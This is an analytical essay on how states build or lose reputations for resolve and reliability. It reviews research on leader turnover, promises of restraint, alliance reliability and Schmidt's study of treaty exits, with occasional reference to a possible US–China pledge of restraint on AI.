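A new leader may have a reputation abroad before facing any international crisis. In August 1981, President Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, although the public sympathised with them and the strike had reduced flights. His national security adviser, Richard Allen, called this "Reagan's first foreign policy decision". *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, 2022) also cites an aide to Tip O'Neill, then Speaker of the House, who reported that Soviet officials in Moscow were impressed. This account is second-hand and does not show that the dismissals changed Soviet policy.

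Goldfien and colleagues argue that observers can learn about a leader's resolve from a domestic choice when it meets two conditions. The choice must involve losses or risks like those of war, such as accepting deaths or risking the loss of power. It must also matter enough to the leader compared with foreign policy. A leader might fight in a minor crisis abroad just to look tough, but one facing a revolt at home is probably thinking about survival, so her response reveals more about her resolve.

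In a June 2021 survey, 1,878 people judged leaders of a fictional country, Arcadia, which was in a dispute with the United States over a sea route. Each saw five descriptions of a leader, with randomly chosen details of what the leader had done in office and how he had come to power. Participants were 26 percentage points more likely to expect a leader to use force if he had fought in an earlier international crisis. The increase was 24 points if he had violently suppressed protests, 11 if he had taken power in a coup, and 7 if he had refused to compromise on health care reform. Giving a controversial speech had a very small effect.

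In a smaller experiment in January 2022, 486 people judged the resolve of a future president of China. Suppressing protests had about two-thirds as much effect on their judgments as standing firm in an earlier crisis. A leader's domestic record can therefore influence how foreigners judge his resolve, but it may be less informative than his conduct abroad.

The same choice could have the opposite effect on the credibility of promises. A leader who has protesters shot may seem more willing to fight but less likely to restrain himself. Jerrold Post, a psychologist who had profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, told Congress in 1990 that Saddam Hussein's swift execution of a fellow plotter during his rise to power showed that for him "commitments and loyalty are matters of circumstance". Goldfien and colleagues' experiments measured only expectations about force, so they do not show how often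 observers judge promises this way.

### When the lesson is about turnover

Rivals may also learn something about a political system that doesn't depend on any one leader's character. Renshon and colleagues note that "the country" in their experiments covers everything that tends to stay when the leader goes, including institutions and parties. An observer could believe that every American president is honest and still conclude from a treaty exit that American commitments often end when power changes hands.

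In the roundtable, Brian Blankenship makes a related suggestion about resolve. If a government keeps producing irresolute leaders, observers may learn something about how the country selects them. They may infer that its public is unwilling to stand firm, or does not care enough to remove leaders who back down.

A hypothetical calculation shows what an observer might learn from a single reversal. Suppose she thinks a state is equally likely to be "steady" or "changeable". In a steady state, a new leader has a 0.1 chance of reversing an inherited commitment, while in a changeable state the chance is 0.5. Before seeing any change of leader, she expects a reversal with a chance of:

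0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

She then sees a new leader reverse a commitment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the state is changeable rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, and the chance of a reversal at the next change of leader becomes:

0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1 ≈ 0.43

Suppose the present leader offers her an agreement, and she is 95 percent sure that this leader will keep it while in office. Without the earlier reversal, she would have put its chance of surviving the next change of leader at 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. She now puts it at 0.95 × 0.57, or about 0.54, even though she trusts the present leader as much as before.

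The three interpretations of a treaty exit therefore make different predictions about a promise from the next president:

| What rivals blame for the exit | Her promise while she is in office | Her promise after she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The president who ordered it | No less credible | No less credible |
| The state's general unreliability | Less credible | Less credible |
| The state's habit of reversing policy when power changes hands | No less credible | Less credible |

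A rival that blames American treaty exits on changes of president could still accept an agreement whose benefits arrive within a single term. It would be more cautious about giving up something it could not get back in return for benefits that depended on later presidents. Elections discourage a leader from bluffing in Guisinger and Smith's model, but they can also bring in a successor who never made the promise.

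If a state changes often enough, its past behaviour may no longer help rivals predict its next decision. In the formal model in Sartori's *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016), a state whose willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes does not acquire a reputation for resolve that affects later challengers. But a rival still has to find out how changeable the state is, and the record is one source of evidence.

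Past actions theory can explain this belief as a reputation, because the observer has used the state's record to learn about a lasting trait. Current calculus theory can explain it too, if it counts domestic politics among a state's present interests. An observer who knew no history could estimate the chance of a reversal from present facts such as the rules for leaving an agreement, the date of the next election and the opposition's attitude. Press had less reason to consider these facts because he studied crises, most of which end before a government changes.

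The theories disagree only if past reversals still affect the observer's estimate once she knows these present facts. Researchers could test this by describing two states that have the same rules and opposition but differ in how often new governments have dropped their predecessors' agreements. Renshon and colleagues varied whether a leader had changed, but not how often such changes had overturned policy. A history of reversals would probably be most informative when the opposition had said little about the agreement, or when its promises were a poor guide to what it did in office.

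## Does a promise of restraint work like a threat?

Press, Hopf and Mercer studied whether a government that has backed down can still make others believe that it will fight. A rival judging a pledge of restraint instead needs to know whether a government will hold back when it would gain by acting. Strength makes a threat more believable but a promise of restraint less so. A strong state loses little by carrying out a threat, but it also loses little by breaking a promise, because the other side can do little to punish it.

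### Why growing strength undermines a promise

Suppose a state would gain 30 by seizing a neighbour's island, but the neighbour could inflict losses of 50 in return. The state would end up 20 worse off, so a threat to seize the island is hard to believe and a promise to leave it alone is easy to believe. Three years later, the state has a much larger navy and the neighbour can inflict losses of only 20. Seizing the island would now leave the state 10 better off, so the threat is believable and the promise no longer is, although the state's record has not changed.

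The neighbour can see the larger navy coming. Suppose the state offers today to leave the island alone for good if the neighbour limits its own forces. The neighbour values a lasting deal at 60, no deal at 40, and a deal that the state breaks in three years at 25. If p is the chance that the state keeps its word, the neighbour should accept only if:

60p + 25(1 − p) > 40

This requires p to be above about 0.43. If the neighbour thinks p is lower, it refuses, even if both sides would prefer a lasting deal to none.

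This is a commitment problem, a standard explanation for war since Fearon (1995). Two governments may know each other's strength exactly and still fail to agree, because the one that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour the deal later. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe this as an especially stark case of a wider problem, which is that a state that is already very powerful may struggle to make its promises credible even if the deal does not change the balance of power.

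Reputation can help if the state would lose something by damaging it. If the state would also lose 15 in later agreements by breaking the promise, seizing the island would leave it 5 worse off, and the promise would be believable again. Cebul and colleagues argue that states can use their reputations as collateral in this way. But they point out that learning about a state's character does not solve a commitment problem. The neighbour may be certain that the state means what it says today and still doubt what it will want in three years.

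Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) describes a case in which a state with a growing advantage made new demands without openly breaking an agreement. The Kingdom of Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to depend on American importers. When the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used this dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

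Military alliances also provide statistical evidence, although they are mostly promises to help rather than to hold back. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) reviews several studies by Brett Ashley Leeds and her co-authors. Leeds found that major powers are likely to break their commitments to minor powers, while minor powers are likely to honour theirs to major ones. With Burcu Savun, she found that a change in one member's military capabilities raised the rate of opportunistic abandonment of an alliance by 152 percent. That figure covers states that grew weaker as well as stronger, so it is better evidence that shifts in power strain promises than that growing strength does.

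Outsiders seem to take such shifts into account. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* argues that when a state becomes much stronger or weaker, its allies' enemies start to doubt that it will honour the alliance, and the data, which cover 1816 to 2000, fit that argument. This is current calculus theory applied to promises, since the enemies are judging a commitment by the present balance of power.

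### The assurance dilemma

Every coercive threat includes a promise not to punish a target that complies, because a target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give in. In a passage that Cebul and colleagues quote, Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies "And if you stop I won't."

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that scholars have explained the success of coercion by the credibility and severity of threats and neglected the promise not to punish a target that complies. He describes an assurance dilemma, in which what a state does to make its threat more credible makes its promise less credible. For example, a government can show it is serious about sanctions by getting its legislature to write them into law, but it may then be unable to lift them when the target complies.

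In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly cites counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method. These low rates are puzzling if strength makes coercion work. Weak assurances could explain them, but so could the selection effect that Fearon described. Governments that would give in easily may do so before anyone threatens them, so the threats go to the stubborn ones.

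Pauly's better evidence comes from four countries that others pressed to give up nuclear weapons programmes. He looks for three reasons why a target might expect punishment after complying, each of which suggests a remedy:

| Why the target expects punishment anyway | What the coercing state can do |
|---|---|
| The same sanctions also punish it for something else | Tie each demand to its own punishment |
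| Another government, or a legislature, could punish it | Show that it controls these potential spoilers |
| Its concession would reveal misdeeds that bring new demands | Show the target that it already knows about them |

South Africa shows the danger of tying several demands to one punishment. Foreign governments wanted it to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief, because the sanctions over apartheid would remain. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions over apartheid. South Africa built its arsenal. In Pauly's account, its white leaders later dismantled it to avoid handing the weapons to a Black-majority government, rather than to win relief from sanctions.

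Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War and admitted inspectors, but it disclosed only what it thought its enemies already knew. During the 1990s, Iraqi leaders came to believe that compliance would never end the sanctions. In recordings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he saw no reason to choose the inspectors.

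Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq. Many people concluded that its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, was frightened into the deal. Pauly finds that he responded to the invasion, and later to Saddam's capture, by demanding assurances. American and British officials kept people who might wreck a deal out of the talks. They also showed the Libyans intelligence on the black-market network that had supplied them, so Qaddafi knew that confessing would reveal little they didn't already know. This evidence shows that he wanted assurances, but not that he would have made a deal without the example of Iraq.

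In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Obama administration told Iran that it was bargaining over the nuclear programme, not missiles or foreign policy. It also obtained a law that limited Congress's power to interfere with sanctions relief. According to Pauly, Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if fear alone produces concessions. But Iran had scaled back its weapons work in 2003, when American threats were severe and nobody had offered it assurances. Pauly regards that as a partial concession, and he accepts that a target will take a weaker assurance to escape a harsher punishment.

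The Libyan and Iranian cases also give reason to doubt the strong form of past actions theory. In 2011, eight years after the Libyan deal, American and British air power helped overthrow Qaddafi. Cebul and colleagues say that the United States arguably broke its assurances. If that form of the theory were right, the overthrow should have made an agreement between Iran and the United States very difficult. Yet the two countries reached one four years later, though Iranian leaders may have demanded more protection because of what happened to Qaddafi.

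In all four cases, a state was threatening the one it wanted to reassure. Pauly excludes other kinds of reassurance between rivals, such as non-aggression pacts, from his theory. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, likewise find that explicit assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A mutual pledge of restraint on AI need not involve any threat, so the trade-off between threats and assurances might not arise. But the stronger side could still break the pledge with less harm to itself, and a rival would have the same reasons to worry about a hostile legislature or revealing secrets to inspectors.

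### An experiment on promises of restraint

Cebul and colleagues tested the effects of power and record together in a March 2018 survey experiment with 1,028 Americans. Participants imagined advising the American government in 2025, as China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations, but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. Advisers explained that these measures meant provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

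The researchers randomly varied two facts. Participants read that either the United States or China was militarily stronger in the region. They also read that China and Vietnam had settled a similar dispute in 2020 by dividing the Paracel Islands, and that China had since either kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for more.

Participants then estimated how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused China's demand, which measured their belief in China's threat. They also estimated how likely China was to do so even if the United States agreed, which measured their distrust of China's promise.

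| What changed in the scenario | Confidence in China's promise (five-point scale) | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was the stronger side | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China had kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | No detectable change | −0.29 |

As the theory predicts, strength made China's threat more believable and its promise less so. A record of keeping the deal made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. The effects are modest. The 0.34-point rise in confidence is a little over a quarter of the typical spread in participants' answers. In a further analysis, the researchers estimated that a good record made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist.

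Strength still helped China on balance, because it increased fear of the threat more than doubt about the promise. Cebul and colleagues think the result could be different for a state whose threats everyone already believes, because it would gain little by looking stronger and might lose a lot of trust. They suggest this is why the United States so often fails to coerce weaker countries, but their experiment did not include such a case.

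The record affected confidence in the promise almost twice as much as power did, even though participants knew which side was stronger. This result is hard to reconcile with a version of current calculus theory in which observers ignore the past once they know the balance of power. A defender of the theory could reply that China's conduct towards Vietnam was evidence of how much it wanted in the region, but Press himself accepts that a record used in this way counts as reputation.

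The design limits what we can infer about how China would respond to an American pledge. The participants were ordinary Americans, and they were given the record to read, as in the conjoint experiments on resolve. The record also concerned a very similar dispute, so the result supports the weak form of past actions theory but does not test the strong form. The researchers argue that assurances would matter more to officials than to the public, because officials would think harder about what a rival might do next. That is plausible, but officials also have other information to weigh against a rival's record.

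### Records of honesty and reliability

Honesty, as well as restraint, could make a state's promise believable. According to Cebul and colleagues' summary, Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states treat each other's diplomatic statements as informative because a state caught bluffing may not be believed when it next needs to deter an attack. A government that would not fight over a minor issue therefore has a reason to admit this and give way. Giving way might lead others to doubt its resolve, but would not damage its reputation for honesty.

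A state can also be honest but unreliable. A government might sign a treaty in good faith and leave it ten years later because its interests have changed. It did not lie, but its honesty does not help a rival that disarmed in return. Cebul and colleagues similarly distinguish honesty from restraint, since a state may bluff in disputes and still keep every formal agreement. Someone judging a pledge of restraint should therefore give more weight to how a state has treated its agreements than to whether it has bluffed.

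Most of the statistical evidence on reliability comes from alliances, where scholars can compare what a state promised with what it did in a war. Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that states keep these commitments about 75 percent of the time, so a broken promise is unusual enough to be informative.

*The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler, 2008) found that states' records of keeping or breaking alliance commitments affect whether they form new alliances and how they behave in disputes. Leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form others. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi et al., 2012) argues that governments consider a potential ally's record alongside more immediate concerns. Researchers have also found that states that uphold their alliances get better terms from new partners, according to *When the world's at stake* in War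 on the Rocks.

Kimball and Alatassi questioned how severe the penalty for violating an alliance is. They checked whether 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 later formed new ones. Of the 18 states that had violated an alliance, 17 formed another (94 percent), compared with 31 of the other 42 (74 percent). They conclude that a violation does not stop a state from finding allies.

Their count does not refute Gibler, though. A state needed only one new alliance in more than half a century to count as having found a partner, and by the time it formed one, the leader who broke the promise had usually left office. Great powers are also more likely than small ones to break their promises, and they are attractive allies whatever their record. Still, the count shows that other governments will overlook a bad record when they want what the state can offer. *International Reputation and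 Alliance Portfolios*, by Narang and LeVeck, finds that unreliable states still form alliances, but these tend to have several members, so one unreliable partner matters less.

The circumstances of a violation also affect the penalty. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a violation is a useful signal only if it separates reliable states from unreliable ones. A state that abandons an ally when keeping the promise would have been easy reveals more about itself than one that does so in hard times, when a reliable state might have done the same. The paper's appendix compares Malta and Mali, which each violated one alliance. The paper's scores imply that Malta should suffer more when it next seeks an ally, although a simple count of violations would treat the two alike. The same reasoning applies in the model of binding and convenience states, where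 an exit provoked by cheating did little damage.

Another study that Kimball and Alatassi review bears on the fear that American promises expire when a new president takes office. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel examined alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. In non-democracies, the chance that a state would opportunistically abandon an alliance was nearly four times greater after a new leader with a different base of support took power. They found no such effect in democracies. This is reassuring about American alliances, but less so about an agreement that one party supports and the other opposes. The Senate has usually approved an American alliance, and a president can much more easily leave an agreement that rests only on a predecessor's signature.

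### What rivals do after a broken promise

Alliance studies show how potential partners treat an unreliable state, but a rival is not looking for an ally and may respond to a broken promise differently. Legal scholars have disagreed about how much a reputation for breaking promises matters. Andrew Guzman measured the damage to a state's reputation by the treaties it would lose or the worse terms it would have to accept. He concluded that these losses were too small to influence decisions about arms agreements or war.

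Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, replies that Guzman left out the most serious losses. A state that breaks a security commitment shows that it does not intend to be bound by limits it accepted. Other governments may then build up their own forces, form alliances against it or end informal cooperation with it. Blandford argues, for example, that Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements helped create the US-led alliance system of the Cold War.

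It is hard to tell how much of such a reaction is due to the broken promise. Soviet troops in Eastern Europe would have alarmed Western governments even if Moscow had never promised free elections there. Blandford accepts that the use of force is threatening in itself, but he claims that a violation draws attention to the threat and gives other states a common point to organise around. His argument is therefore stronger for a breach than for a lawful treaty exit, because a state that gives notice and leaves has not broken the agreement. Rivals may still conclude that it wanted to be free of the limits.

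Mercer's theory is that observers attribute behaviour to a state's character only when they dislike the behaviour. If he is right, a state would get little credit for keeping a promise of restraint, because its rival would assume that the state had no choice or nothing to gain by cheating. But the rival would attribute a broken promise to the state's character, so even a government that follows Mercer's advice not to fight for its reputation has good reason to worry about breaking its word.

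Mao Zedong's reaction to the American advance in Korea fits this prediction, because he inferred a lasting intention from an act he disliked. Thomas Christensen, whose study Cebul and colleagues cite, found that when American forces crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao became convinced that the United States had aggressive aims and dismissed its later promises of restraint. But the advance was also changing the military balance on China's border, so he had present reasons to distrust those promises.

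The prediction that a kept promise earns little credit is harder to assess. Cebul and colleagues cite Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and later signed a series of treaties to reassure his neighbours. In their account, this reputation for restraint delayed an alliance between Russia and France for decades. If so, governments that feared Germany did give it some credit. France was less likely to be reassured, since Germany had annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871.

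In the survey experiment, every participant read either that China had kept its deal or that it had demanded more. Without a group that read nothing about Vietnam, we cannot tell how much of the 0.34-point difference came from credit for restraint and how much from a penalty for demanding more. If Mercer is right, nearly all of it came from the penalty.

LeVeck and Narang's results suggest that Mercer's rule is too simple for promises. If observers always blamed character for behaviour they disliked, they would judge a state that broke its promise in hard times as harshly as any other. Yet potential allies seem to make allowances for hard times. They may do so more easily than the abandoned ally because they did not suffer. A rival that has just lost the benefit of an agreement might be less forgiving than a government that only watched.

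In Mercer's theory, a rival's conclusions also depend on what it wanted. A government that was itself tired of a treaty's limits might welcome the other side's exit and draw no conclusion about that state's character.

### How far the critics' findings reach

*Revisiting Reputation* describes the critics as claiming that reputations for resolve do not form. Their evidence concerns governments that retreated, and we can learn little from it about governments that broke their word. The officials Press studied may have been right to ignore Khrushchev's lapsed ultimatums and still have had good reason to remember his false assurance about missiles in Cuba. Hopf's finding that Soviet leaders learned nothing about Europe from American defeats in the Third World is better evidence of how far observers generalize from a retreat than of how far they generalize from a broken treaty.

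Most of the crises Press studied ended within months, so an official who knew the other side's present power and interests knew most of what she needed to judge its threats. A pledge of restraint has to hold for years, during which the balance of power, the government and the value of cheating may all change. Present interests are then a poorer guide to whether a state will keep its pledge, so its record may matter more.

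Current calculus theory can still explain much about promises. It predicts that rivals will distrust a pledge from a state whose lead is growing, even if that state has never broken an agreement, and evidence from alliances and the survey experiment supports this. A rival's distrust is therefore weak evidence that it is judging the state by its record. A better test would use cases in which a state's record and its temptation to break the agreement would lead rivals to opposite judgments, such as a state that has left several treaties but would gain almost nothing by breaking the next one.

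## What happens to a state's later agreements after it leaves a treaty?

Most treaties allow their members to leave, so an exit is harder to interpret than a broken promise. The conditions for leaving vary. A state can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, as Huikuri (2023) notes, but no state could leave the Paris Agreement on climate change during its first three years. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep applying it to existing investments for another 20 years.

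### What a lawful exit reveals

Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties* that a state leaving a treaty has to announce it, whereas a state breaching one often hides the fact while the others go on complying. Because governments can often cheat with little risk of being caught, Helfer argues, a state that leaves openly may be signalling that it will "play by the rules" of later treaties too, and its reputation may then suffer very little.

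He does not think this is true of every exit. A state that joins many treaties and rarely leaves one still looks cooperative, but a state that leaves repeatedly may damage its reputation about as much as violating its treaties would. The earlier model of binding and convenience states gives a similar result. After one unprovoked exit, the probability that a state was the convenience type was 0.75. That probability falls to about 0.43 if the state also stays in two other treaties, and rises to 0.90 if it instead leaves a second treaty.

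The timing of an exit matters too, because a state may collect its benefits under a treaty and leave before it has done its own part. Helfer's example is the risk that Iran would develop civilian nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, leave with 90 days' notice and convert the facilities to make weapons. He thinks such an exit harms a state's reputation almost as much as a breach.

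An exit after an unexpected change in circumstances is easier to excuse, but observers may disagree about whether the excuse is genuine. In March 2005 the United States left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice decide disputes about consular rights. The court had heard three cases about foreigners on death row in the United States. The State Department said the court had interpreted the consular treaty in an unexpected way, and promised to comply with the existing judgments. A sceptic could reply that the United States left because the court had ruled against it.

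### Schmidt's study of 222 exits

Helfer offered his account of reputation as a conjecture. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt tested whether governments become less willing to share treaties with a state that has left one. His data, from the United Nations treaty registry, cover 2,579 multilateral treaties for the years 1945 to 2010, which states joined 74,255 times and left 1,430 times.

Many of the withdrawals were joint decisions, such as the dissolution of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. In 572 cases, one state left while others stayed. Because one exit can prompt others, Schmidt concentrated on the first such exit from each treaty, which left 222 cases. He compared three explanations of what should follow:

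| Explanation | Members of the abandoned treaty | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| The exit merely reflects changed interests or power | They cooperate less with the leaver before it exits | The exit itself has no effect |
| The exit gives the leaver a general reputation for unreliability | They cooperate less after the exit | They also cooperate less after the exit |
| Direct experience of the exit damages relations | They cooperate less after the exit | They do not change |

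The first explanation resembles current calculus theory, and the second resembles the strong form of past actions theory. The third is Schmidt's own argument that members react more strongly because the leaver has abandoned a commitment it shared with them and because they bear the losses. In 2017, for example, the chair of the Least Developed Countries group called an American exit from the Paris Agreement a "betrayal".

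Schmidt measured each government's cooperation with the leaver by counting the treaties it ratified each year that the leaver had already joined. In 1975, for instance, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so its score towards the United States that year was four.

If members' scores fell after an exit, the cause might be that governments everywhere were ratifying fewer treaties. Schmidt therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. He illustrates it with seven imaginary states, A to G. State C leaves a treaty to which A and B also belong. Before the exit, A and B together make three ratifications of treaties that C has joined, an average of 1.5 each. Afterwards they make one, an average of 0.5. The other four states make four such ratifications before the exit and two afterwards,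 so their average falls from 1 to 0.5. The estimated effect is:

(0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1) = −0.5

The members' average fell by 1, but the non-members' average fell by 0.5 even though no state had left a treaty they belonged to. Under this design, only the remaining 0.5 counts as the effect of the exit.

This works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the exit. Schmidt therefore compared each member with up to five non-members that had cooperated with the departing state to a similar degree over the previous four years. He also matched them on characteristics such as trade, military power and democracy.

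Schmidt estimated that members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the state that left over seven years than they otherwise would have. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and 9.8 percent after four years. The average treaty had about 25 members, and at their earlier rate they would have made 368 such ratifications over the period. The estimate implies 29 fewer, or slightly more than one per member. Schmidt's working paper and the version published in the *American Journal of Political Science* give the same main estimate.

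### Direct experience or general reputation?

Governments usually quarrel over a treaty for some time before one of them leaves, so if changed interests explained the later fall in cooperation, cooperation should have begun to fall before the exit. Schmidt tested this by moving the date of each exit up to five years earlier in his data, and found no consistent decline. States that left a treaty joined fewer treaties afterward, but they did not avoid their former partners more than they avoided other states.

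These checks cannot rule out the effect of another change that happens at the same time as the exit. For example, a new government might leave a treaty and start a trade dispute with the other members in the same month. Those members might then avoid new agreements with the state because of the dispute rather than the exit.

Schmidt's case against a general reputation rests on states that were not members of the treaty. Exits are public, so these states could have learned that the leaver was unreliable, but on average their behaviour did not change detectably. Schmidt also found a larger effect for treaties with at least 20 members. If non-members had simply not noticed the exits, the gap between members and non-members should instead have been widest for small, obscure treaties.

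Mercer's theory of attribution could explain this pattern, since only the remaining members have reason to dislike the exit and so to blame it on the leaver's character. By contrast, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that bystanders do seem to respond to retreats in military disputes. This may be because any rival can try to exploit a state that looks weak, while a government gains little by avoiding a state that left somebody else's treaty.

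Schmidt's result supports a weak form of past actions theory, in which a state's record matters mainly to the states that its exit affected. States that learn from direct experience are still learning from the record, so the result does not support the version of current calculus theory in which past behaviour is irrelevant.

For the treaty's other members, the damage from an exit could spread to other subjects. Schmidt separated economic and security treaties, where an exit can directly harm the other members, from environmental and human rights treaties, where the harm is usually more diffuse. Some treaties belonged to both groups. After a state left a treaty in either group, the other members joined fewer treaties in that group with it. After exits from economic or security treaties, they also joined fewer environmental and human rights treaties with the state that left.

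Spillovers in the other direction were weaker, and some of the decline may have begun before the exit. The spillovers also shrank when Schmidt removed treaties that belonged to both groups. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that a state has an entirely separate reputation for each issue.

The effect was larger for exits likely to attract attention, such as exits by major powers and exits from treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, who handles major agreements open to every country. Leaving an international organization's founding charter also did more damage than leaving other treaties.

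### France leaves a NATO agreement in 1966

Schmidt supplements the statistics with the case of France, which withdrew in March 1966 from what he calls the NATO status of forces agreement. France remained in the alliance, but allied forces had to leave French territory and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels.

President Charles de Gaulle had openly disliked NATO's military arrangements for years, and in 1965 other members began preparing for France to leave them. If they were only updating their view of French interests, the announcement should have made little difference. President Johnson still expected anger, and ordered American officials to avoid "attempts at reprisals". When de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American troops had to leave, Rusk asked whether that included the dead Americans in military cemeteries. Senior American and West German officials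 later sought tougher terms for letting French troops stay in Germany, partly to punish France.

Over the next three years, NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France relative to other states. But de Gaulle was challenging American leadership in other ways too, and travelled to Moscow and Phnom Penh in the year of the exit to assert French independence. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the exit from that of the rest of his policy.

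The Soviet Union saw an opportunity, and its ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. The offer shows that a state's rivals may welcome an exit that angers its allies, but not that Soviet leaders trusted French promises, since they had an obvious interest in dividing NATO. Because the Soviet Union had never belonged to the agreement, the case also reveals little about how a rival reacts when the other side leaves a treaty between them.

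Cooperation with France returned to its earlier level by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. Many allied officials had thought they could wait for him to go, which suggests that they blamed de Gaulle more than France. Across the other exits, though, Schmidt found about the same effect whether or not the state that left changed leaders in the following years. This is evidence that a new president doesn't automatically start with a clean record. However, the comparison includes every change of leader, so some of the new leaders may have supported the exit.

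### How far the finding reaches

Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the average mostly describes other kinds of agreement. Schmidt had to exclude bilateral treaties because the registry often doesn't show which state ended them. One of his analyses found no statistically significant effect for multilateral treaties with fewer than 19 members. A pledge of restraint on AI between the United States and China would be a security agreement with two members, so the study offers little direct evidence about it.

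The size of the effect also depends on the method and the period. Schmidt's simpler regressions, which did not match members with similar non-members, found a decline of between 2 and 3.4 percent, and no detectable effect for exits before 1980. His main method found a weaker but still significant effect between 1962 and 1991, and the strongest and most consistent effect after the Soviet Union collapsed. Schmidt suggests that relations between the great powers may explain the difference between periods. If so, his average could overstate how much an exit would matter during a rivalry between the United States and China.

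There is some reason to think that states take account of a major power's exit from a treaty even if they never joined it. When major powers left treaties, non-members also seemed to cooperate with them slightly less. This would happen if leaving a treaty hurt a state's general reputation. The evidence is only a small dip in the averages, but it concerns major powers, and the United States is one.

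The registry mostly records lawful exits. Only two of the 222 broke the treaty's notice rules. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left an agreement on visas for refugees in 2003, and China left the International Rice Commission without giving the required six months' notice. The registry omits states that stop complying without formally leaving. It also does not record why a state left, so Schmidt could not compare exits that followed another member's cheating with unprovoked ones. He expects the missing breaches and the many trivial exits in the data to make his estimate too low.

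The largest gap is that Schmidt measured treaty ratification, which is an imperfect sign of trust. A government can ratify a treaty with 100 members without trusting every one of them. Another may punish the leaver by refusing to join a treaty, yet still believe that the leaver would keep its word. Rusk's remark to de Gaulle expressed anger and did not predict what France would do next, which is what a rival weighing a pledge of restraint needs to know about the state making it. The study is therefore better evidence that exits damage relations than that they make promises less credible. The alliance studies have a similar limit.

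Damaged relations can still make it harder to reach an agreement. In a later article, *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, Schmidt (2024) finds that the remaining members reform a treaty more often after a state leaves it. But similar treaties with comparable memberships undergo fewer reforms, and Schmidt concludes that this loss outweighs the gain. An exit from an agreement between two states would not bring even that gain, because there would be no agreement left to reform.

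### Leaving international organizations

States leave international organizations as well as treaties, and research on these exits helps explain what a departing government wants. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief for the United Nations University (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026), counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries. The rate has not risen recently.

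The brief describes withdrawal as damaging to a state's reputation as a reliable partner, both with other governments and in financial markets. It draws on the pair's 2025 book and does not estimate the size of the damage. It supports the view that exits harm a state's reputation, but it does not establish whether states outside the organization also lose trust in the state that left.

According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, governments usually leave, or threaten to leave, to bargain for change. By some calculations, they carry out only about 10 percent of their threats. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for itself, particularly in comparison with China, and stayed. An observer who concluded from the announcement that the United States wanted to end cooperation would have been wrong, but one who had relied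 on the old terms would have learned that the United States was willing to reopen them.

States that leave treaties also tend to be losing power and to have moved away from the other members' policies. Their former partners may therefore sign fewer agreements with them because the two sides now disagree more, even if trust is unchanged. But if disagreement had grown gradually, cooperation should have fallen before the exits. In Schmidt's data it generally did not, so growing disagreement is unlikely to explain his whole result.

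About half of the states that withdraw later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, under President Reagan and rejoined in 2003. It left again in 2018 under President Trump, returned in 2023 under President Biden, and announced in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026. An exit therefore need not end cooperation permanently. But the last three decisions each followed a change of party in the White House, which could lead other governments to expect American commitments to change with the president. A return would also help less after a broken pledge of restraint, because rejoining would not remove a dangerous capability that one side had developed in the interval.

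Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals do not generally cause an organization to collapse, although a founding member's departure can hasten its end. Arias reports in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that public support for global cooperation also remains largely intact when the United States disengages. But people can keep supporting the Paris Agreement while losing confidence in American promises, so an institution's survival is weak evidence that its former member is still credible.

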